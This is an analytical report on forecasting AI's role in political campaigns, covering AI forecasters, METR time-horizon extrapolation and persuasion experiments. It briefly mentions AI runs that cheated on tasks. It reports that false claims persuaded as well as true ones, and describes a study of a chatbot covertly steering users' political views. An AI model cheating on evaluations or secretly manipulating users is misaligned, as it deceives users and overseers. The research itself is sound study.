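None of the four groups specialises in campaigns, which matters because skill at predicting technology may not extend to politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the coming years of AI. The essay's technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would turn into agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. One essay is a small sample, but the pattern fits the older finding that people predict technologies better than they predict the effects of those technologies.

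For the 2028 forecast, it makes sense to consult different people about different conditions. AI researchers and company staff can better judge whether AI will be able to plan a campaign. Campaign managers know more about whether they would let it, although their jobs give them a reason to say no. Superforecasters are useful for combining these judgments because they are less likely to forget a condition.

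### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, forecasting systems built around language models were a fifth candidate. Companies such as Cassi AI, Preseen and FutureSearch build them by adding programs that search for evidence, divide a question into parts and combine several estimates. ForecastBench compares such systems with superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

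In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for AI. But forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable and still differ in accuracy. If Google DeepMind's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 14% of the time, which is too often for the gap to establish a difference.

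Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast*. Its main complaints were these:

- The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which do better.
- Some "market" questions are really about data. One asked whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.
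- AI systems may be copying. The forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that it had seen.
- On American interest rates, an AI system tested by the Financial Times only matched the market, while superforecasters beat it.

The first objection is serious because the 2024 superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges. To compare them, the Institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty, but this adjustment becomes less reliable as the human scores age. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

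Copying is also a fair suspicion, but it applies to both sides. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had seen and found that none had reliably beaten those prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The interest-rate example is weaker evidence than it sounds. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' advantage on that decision was only about 0.006 in Brier score.

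Metaculus avoids comparing bots with old human scores by giving professional forecasters and bots the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in 2026.

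The bots' success comes partly from how much research they can do. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he explains that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He used to think human judgement mattered more than such research, but now suspects that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

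### From months to decades

All of these results concern questions that resolve soon. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters. Over such periods, a forecaster gains a lot from finding the latest figures and knowing how much they usually change. Neither helps much with forecasts for 2045, which may depend mostly on inventions that don't exist yet.

Nobody can yet check an AI's 20-year forecasts, because the systems are too new. Giving a current model the questions that Tetlock's volunteers answered in 1997 would not test its forecasting ability, because its training text describes what happened next. Researchers could train a model only on older text, but that would be a different model from the one people want forecasts from.

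In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked for a long-range forecast of the chance that Americans will catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. FutureSearch's system read 212 sources in about five minutes, for $8, and estimated 7%. Preseen's estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put it between 5% and 10%. The agreement suggests the systems are competent, but it doesn't show that 7% is right. All three may have reasoned in the same way from the same failures to find a vaccine, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

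There is already some evidence that short-term forecasting skill doesn't carry over to questions about AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Alexander also reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Specialists he spoke to think the systems have improved but are still behind superforecasters. This weakness matters because a forecast of AI running a campaign is largely a chain of conditional questions.

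An AI forecaster is still useful for long-range work. It can estimate 20 conditions in an afternoon, repeat the exercise with different wording, and check its answers for contradictions. The same service from a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars.

### Combining forecasts

When several forecasters disagree, the simplest remedy is to average them, so that some of their errors cancel out. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of *s*, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. For *n* forecasters:

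standard deviation of the average's error = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If people's errors are independent, averaging ten people reduces the typical error to 32% of one person's, and averaging 300 reduces it to 6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten people reduce it to 74% and 300 only to 71%. AI experts read the same papers and watch the same product launches, so surveying thousands of them may be little better than asking ten well-chosen people. Grace and colleagues note that the band around the average in their own chart narrowed in 2023 because the sample had grown, and that respondents did not agree any more than before.

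Adding forecasters can make the average forecast worse. The ten best bots on Metaculus nearly matched the professionals, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. Selecting people by their records should also help with long-range forecasts, provided that some forecasters have relevant records.

The method of averaging matters when somebody gives an extreme answer. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%. Replacing the 1% with 0.01% hardly changes the average, although the first forecaster now thinks the event is a hundred times less likely. Another method is to convert the two probabilities to odds, multiply them, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. This gives about 9% for the first pair and 1% for the second. It gives extreme forecasts more influence, which is a mistake if the forecasters' confidence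 is careless. With a large group, the median is safer because a few extreme answers can't move it far.

No method of averaging works well when forecasters fall into camps. Half of a panel might be sure that AI will first play the bigger role in a presidential campaign between 2028 and 2036, and the other half that this will happen between 2060 and 2072. The panel's combined 50% date could then be reported as 2048, when no panellist expects it to happen. A campaign consultant planning a career would do better to know both camps' ranges.

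LEAP's experts are divided enough for this to be a concern. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in their forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the split is exactly even, the combined forecast is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own. The panel was asked what share of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The median answer was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. These figures could reflect two camps or one evenly spread crowd. Telling which requires the full set of answers and the panellists' reasons.

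If there are camps, a forecaster can keep the camps' estimates separate and weight each by the probability that the camp is right. Suppose one camp gives AI a 60% chance of playing the bigger role by 2032, because it expects managers to copy any rival who wins with AI, and the other gives it 5%, because it expects voters to ignore bots. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 32.5%. Suppose that in 2028 millions of voters hold long conversations with campaign bots, which was three times as likely if the first camp is right as if the second is. The weights become 75% and 25%, and the combined forecast rises to about 46%, even if neither camp changes its estimate.

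## Can a trend in AI performance be extended to a date?

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on opinions can measure AI's performance, extend the trend and see when it reaches the milestone. METR's task time horizon is the best-known measure for this purpose, because it expresses AI's progress in human working time. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method:

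1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes an average of the times of those who succeed. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the people have about five years' experience on average. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times. Software can mark the answers, and reviewers check for runs in which the AI cheated.
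3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is a logistic one. For a task that takes a person time *t*, and an AI with a 50% horizon of *h*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two values imply a *β* of about 0.81, which can be used to estimate GPT-5's success rate at other task lengths.

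| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though people often take it to be the time an AI can work by itself. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

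### From three hours to eight

Wijk and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) put it at roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information.

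On 8 May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours at the same success rate requires 1.37 doublings, because eight hours is 2.58 times 3.1 hours and the base-2 logarithm of 2.58 is 1.37. Multiplying 1.37 by the doubling time gives the wait.

| Doubling time | Wait from May 2026 | AI reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 9.6 months | Late February 2027 |
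| 4 months | 5.5 months | Late October 2026 |
| 3.6 months | 4.9 months | Early October 2026 |

The experts in the LEAP survey, who answered in April and May, gave a median date of 2030 for this milestone, and the superforecasters gave 2028. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their other answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is a doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. For it to take until mid-2030, the horizon would have to double only every 34 months after 2026. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown, or doubted that METR could measure horizons that long. Or many may have named a year without working out what it implied.

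METR published the Mythos Preview result three days before the survey closed, and it nearly matched the experts' forecast for the end of the year. AI's 80% horizon has probably passed eight hours since then. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to 50% success, and the 50% and 80% horizons differ by the same factor as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon is about seven hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) includes a higher estimate, reconstructed from models' scores on other tests, of 26.7 hours on 1 September. The trend line therefore did much better than the experts, and somewhat better than the superforecasters.

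Extending a trend has also produced forecasts that were too low. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have given a forecast of about one hour for May 2026, and a four-month doubling time about two hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar miss. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend had suggested slightly less than 20 hours. Within two months METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she already considered her forecast much too low. A working week is about 40 hours, so by November AI had reached the upper end of her range.

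### Will the curve keep its shape?

Extending the trend assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate, but many technologies grow quickly and then level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit this pattern at least as well as steady doubling. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve.

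A sigmoid is at half its maximum height at the inflection point. The best models on either side of that date were OpenAI's o3, at 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, at 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve therefore implied that the 50% horizon would never go much above three or four hours. When the paper came out in February 2026, METR had already published a result of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, added later that month, was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the curve's maximum.

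The better fit was misleading partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes and squared them. A 20% error on a two-hour horizon then counts 3,600 times as much as a 20% error on a two-minute one, so a curve can score well by matching the last few models even if it fits the earlier ones poorly. METR had warned about the related problem that when all the data come from the rising part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

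Their other model treats AI's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own S-curve. It put the inflection points at November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Five months after the second date, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) still described some abilities as improving exponentially.

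The reasoning behind this model is more convincing than its dates. Ge and colleagues show mathematically that several S-curves in succession can look like one steady exponential when their effects multiply. The growth lasts as long as each new technology takes off before the previous one levels off. Extending the trend to 2035 therefore assumes several breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. Ge and colleagues also say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible.

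*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. The horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, while companies were rapidly moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the computing budget, that share can't keep growing as fast. The post predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

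### How good are the measurements?

An extrapolation also depends on the starting value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. If the human times were wrong by as much as individuals differ, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

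A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, which moves any forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the milestone is. An error of one month moves the date for eight-hour tasks by only 1.4 months, but the date for 2,000-hour tasks (about one working year) by more than nine months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would look longer than it is.

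A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best 80% horizon was still at 25 minutes in August 2025, so some of its earlier growth required little improvement in ability. The same effect can't explain the growth from three hours to eight, because difficulty rises steadily with length in that range.

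The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported that most of the tasks used to measure its original horizons took people eight hours or less. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer tasks. In the update's full title, METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

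Some of the apparent acceleration may come from METR's switch to a new version of its measure, which Costa examined. The new measure doubles about 1.2 times for each doubling of the old one, so progress that doubled the old measure in seven months would double the new one in less than six. Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to August 2026, also found that only seven of 62 AI systems had both a published 50% horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. None of the closed models released in 2026 had such an estimate. Forecasters therefore can't reliably tell how much of the trend depends on growing computing power, or how much it would slow if companies ran short of chips or money.

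Costa also found that 52 of the quantitative results in the record (73%) came from METR's programme. These results come from the same set of tasks, so a flaw in the tasks would affect them all, and they don't count as independent confirmations. Costa doesn't blame METR, since the audit was possible only because METR documents its methods and mistakes. Other organisations could remedy the lack of independent results by running their own long series of measurements.

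### Sudden jumps

Some measures hardly move for a while and then rise suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

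Nobody could have predicted this from a trend line drawn in March. A series of scores near zero doesn't show whether AI is about to succeed or is still decades away, because the scores don't reflect partial progress. METR's measure is smoother, partly because its tasks range from seconds to many hours, so the best models can always just barely do some of them. But it still moves in steps, and Mythos Preview alone raised the best 80% horizon from 1.5 to 3.1 hours.

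The setup also makes a large difference, since the same model's two November scores are about 30 points apart. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, explains that the earlier 99.9% depended on an adapter that lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. This is similar to how people use the product, but OpenAI's chart compared the result with scores from older models that had no such help. On the standard setup, which avoids that problem, scores still rose from under 1% to 70.3%. ARC Prize called the September result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that AI's other abilities improved as much.

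### A full model is only as good as its inputs

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, combines trends like METR's with assumptions about how AI speeds up AI research. Its best-known milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. When the group replaced its original model in December 2025, its forecast date for this milestone moved later by three to five years, mainly because of the change of model.

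AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved earlier in about three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

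The table shows how these two inputs affect a simple extrapolation, which starts from 1.5 hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Automated coder needs three years | Automated coder needs one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | October 2031 | January 2031 |
| 4 months | April 2030 | October 2029 |

The two changes together bring the date forward by two years. The doubling time comes from data, but the required horizon is a guess about what a software engineer's job involves, and no test can show whether one year or three is right. The group's own dates are earlier than those in the table because the group also assumes that better AI will speed up further progress.

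By November 2026 the forecast had moved again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. Provided nobody deliberately slows development, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather replace all its researchers with it than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

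The group's full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for this researcher. Several simpler calculations by Lifland and colleagues give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The results are less independent than they seem, because several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. Newsroom America describes the METR study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

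Their record gives some reason to take the forecast seriously. *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, described progress up to superintelligence year by year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, which they later revised to 75%. That is fairly good for such a detailed forecast, although progress was slower than predicted. Because the model's predicted date moved years later and then years earlier within 12 months, the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for supplying a date.

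### From test scores to real work

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and few jobs consist of such tasks. The people METR times are also new to each task. An employee who knows the project might need 20 minutes for work that takes a newcomer two hours, so an AI's horizon would be shorter if METR timed employees instead. METR also found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it.

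Several trials in November 2026 showed how large the difference between test scores and performance on real work can be. Epoch AI tried six leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Astra on these tasks, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of test scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Two of Anthropic's models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. One small research group's tasks may not represent office work in general, but they were real, and the graders knew what good work looked like.

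OpenAI's figures come from its own research. In September, it said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. These figures put the 50% horizon for OpenAI's everyday research at around two to four hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

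Naam argues that the gap is even larger at 80% success. In his comparison, the horizons expected from the models' test scores were 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's. Another of his comparisons implies that the actual 80% horizon at OpenAI was only about 12 minutes. He also found that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

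Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some real tasks are impossible. The second objection could explain much of the gap at 80%. If one in ten of the tasks that researchers give to AI were impossible, an AI would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. But impossible tasks can't explain why AI failed most of the inference tasks, unless most of those were impossible. The 33-fold estimate of the gap is uncertain, but both OpenAI's figures and Epoch AI's trial support the view that METR's horizons are much too long for ordinary work.

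A constant gap would delay a milestone without preventing it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if real work improves as fast as the tests. If the gap is growing, as Naam believes, the delay will be longer.

Even when AI does a task well, the organisation using it may not produce much more. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study of programmers' use of AI by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One simple explanation is that people must still decide what to build, check the code and fix problems. If coding made up 36% of the work on a release and nothing else got faster, making coding 2.8 times as fast would increase releases by 30%, and even making it instant would increase them by only 56%.

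### What this means for campaigning

Nobody has measured a time horizon for campaign work, so a forecaster has neither a starting value nor a doubling time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the same trends applied to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth elsewhere but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Campaign work could be near either end of that range.

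Different campaign jobs also involve tasks of very different lengths. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same logic, a million ten-minute conversations with voters are a ten-minute task, and AI's horizon on software has long exceeded ten minutes. Managing the campaign is closer to one long task, because each decision about money or message depends on earlier decisions and their results.

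Suppose that managing a campaign is a single 2,000-hour task and that AI is as good at it as at software. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in October 2031 if it doubles every seven months. Both dates are after the 2028 election. The 50% horizon could reach 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028 if it was at 40 hours in November 2026, but campaigns will have hired their managers long before then. The assumption that AI is as good at campaign management as at software is also optimistic. If campaign management had the 33-fold gap that Naam found in research, the dates would be at least a year and a half later.

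AI could still play the bigger role without managing a whole campaign by itself. A manager could divide the work into pieces of a few hours and check each one, so the AI would need a much shorter horizon. If Lifland and colleagues' forecast is right and AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, it could also do nearly all of a campaign's desk work. To reach that point, it would have to improve very quickly at the kind of task where it is now weakest. Newsroom America reports that METR's latest tests included some that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

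Slow feedback may explain part of this weakness, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. AI could therefore improve quickly at writing fundraising emails, which bring in money within days, and much more slowly at campaign strategy.

Researchers could start to measure a horizon for campaign work by timing experienced staff on tasks such as drafting a mailing, planning a week of canvassing or dividing a state's advertising budget. Independent professionals could grade the staff's work and the AI's without knowing which was which. This would give forecasters a trend for tasks of up to a few weeks, but the grades would reflect the professionals' beliefs about what wins elections, and research suggests those beliefs are often wrong.

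## What do experiments and the 2026 US elections show about AI campaigning?

Persuasion is the campaign skill researchers can test most easily, and they have now compared AI with professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

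The human experts had a good reason to try hard, because the best in each group could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The canvassers, who took part in a later experiment, came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and AI moved it by about 13 points.

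| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, with about 55 words per message and a minute and a half between messages. Without that restriction, it answered within a second and its messages averaged 294 words.

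AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it says. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so comparing the two AIs doesn't show which matters most.

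Campaigns send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and few voters would expect a 294-word reply on their phones. A campaign's texting bot may therefore perform more like the restricted AI. It would still be a very good campaigner, because the restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice as far as ordinary members of the public did. Most campaign volunteers are presumably closer in skill to the public than to world champions.

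Most of the effect had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wanted the full benefit would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or talk to them repeatedly.

### From opinions to actions

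Campaigns need people to vote, donate and volunteer, and a change of opinion may not lead to any of these, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. Participants talked by text with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group.

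The AI raised about three times as much as the canvassers, but the ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The experiment also put the canvassers at a disadvantage by making them type, when they usually talk to people face to face. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

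In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

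The instructions that made an AI best at changing opinions did not make it best at collecting signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed most among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Campaigns also distinguish persuading opponents or undecided voters from mobilising supporters, so evidence that an AI is good at one is weak evidence about the other.

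Neither team measured voting. Signing a petition takes a minute or two on a device the participant is already holding, while voting may require registering, travelling and queuing, so AI's effect on turnout could be much smaller than its effect on petitions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also point to field experiments which consistently show that in-person contact, which a chatbot can't provide, mobilises people better than other methods.

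### Getting the conversation

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, examined what happens when an AI has to wait for an opportunity. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

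- In the hidden persuasion group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could bring up the subject naturally.
- The control group used the same chatbot without that instruction.
- The open persuasion group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view of basic income.

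Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. They estimated that the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and hidden persuasion by about one point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

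The main problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden persuasion group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the topic mentioned, even though the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's chatbot.

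The arguments were also weak when they did appear. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received one was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to continue using it.

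This experiment most resembles an AI company secretly instructing its chatbot to favour a policy. A campaign's own bot can argue openly, so it could be as persuasive as the AI in the open conversation, but the campaign still has to find people who want to talk to it. Only about 0.9% of the people reached by one of Chen and colleagues' advertisements wrote at least two messages to their chatbot. If each of those people had moved 21 points, as participants in the open conversation did, the whole audience would have shifted by about 0.19 points. If the effect then faded to a seventh, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 0.03 points would remain. Very few elections are decided by a smaller margin than that, although the 2000 election in Florida was.

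Even this calculation probably overestimates the effect. Participants are paid to spend a quarter of an hour reading the messages, and nobody from the other side argues with them before they give their answer. The researchers also picked subjects on which people might be easy to persuade. The debaters chose policies they expected to argue well, and Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans have no firm opinion about it. In a presidential election, by contrast, most voters have a firm opinion about both candidates by the autumn.

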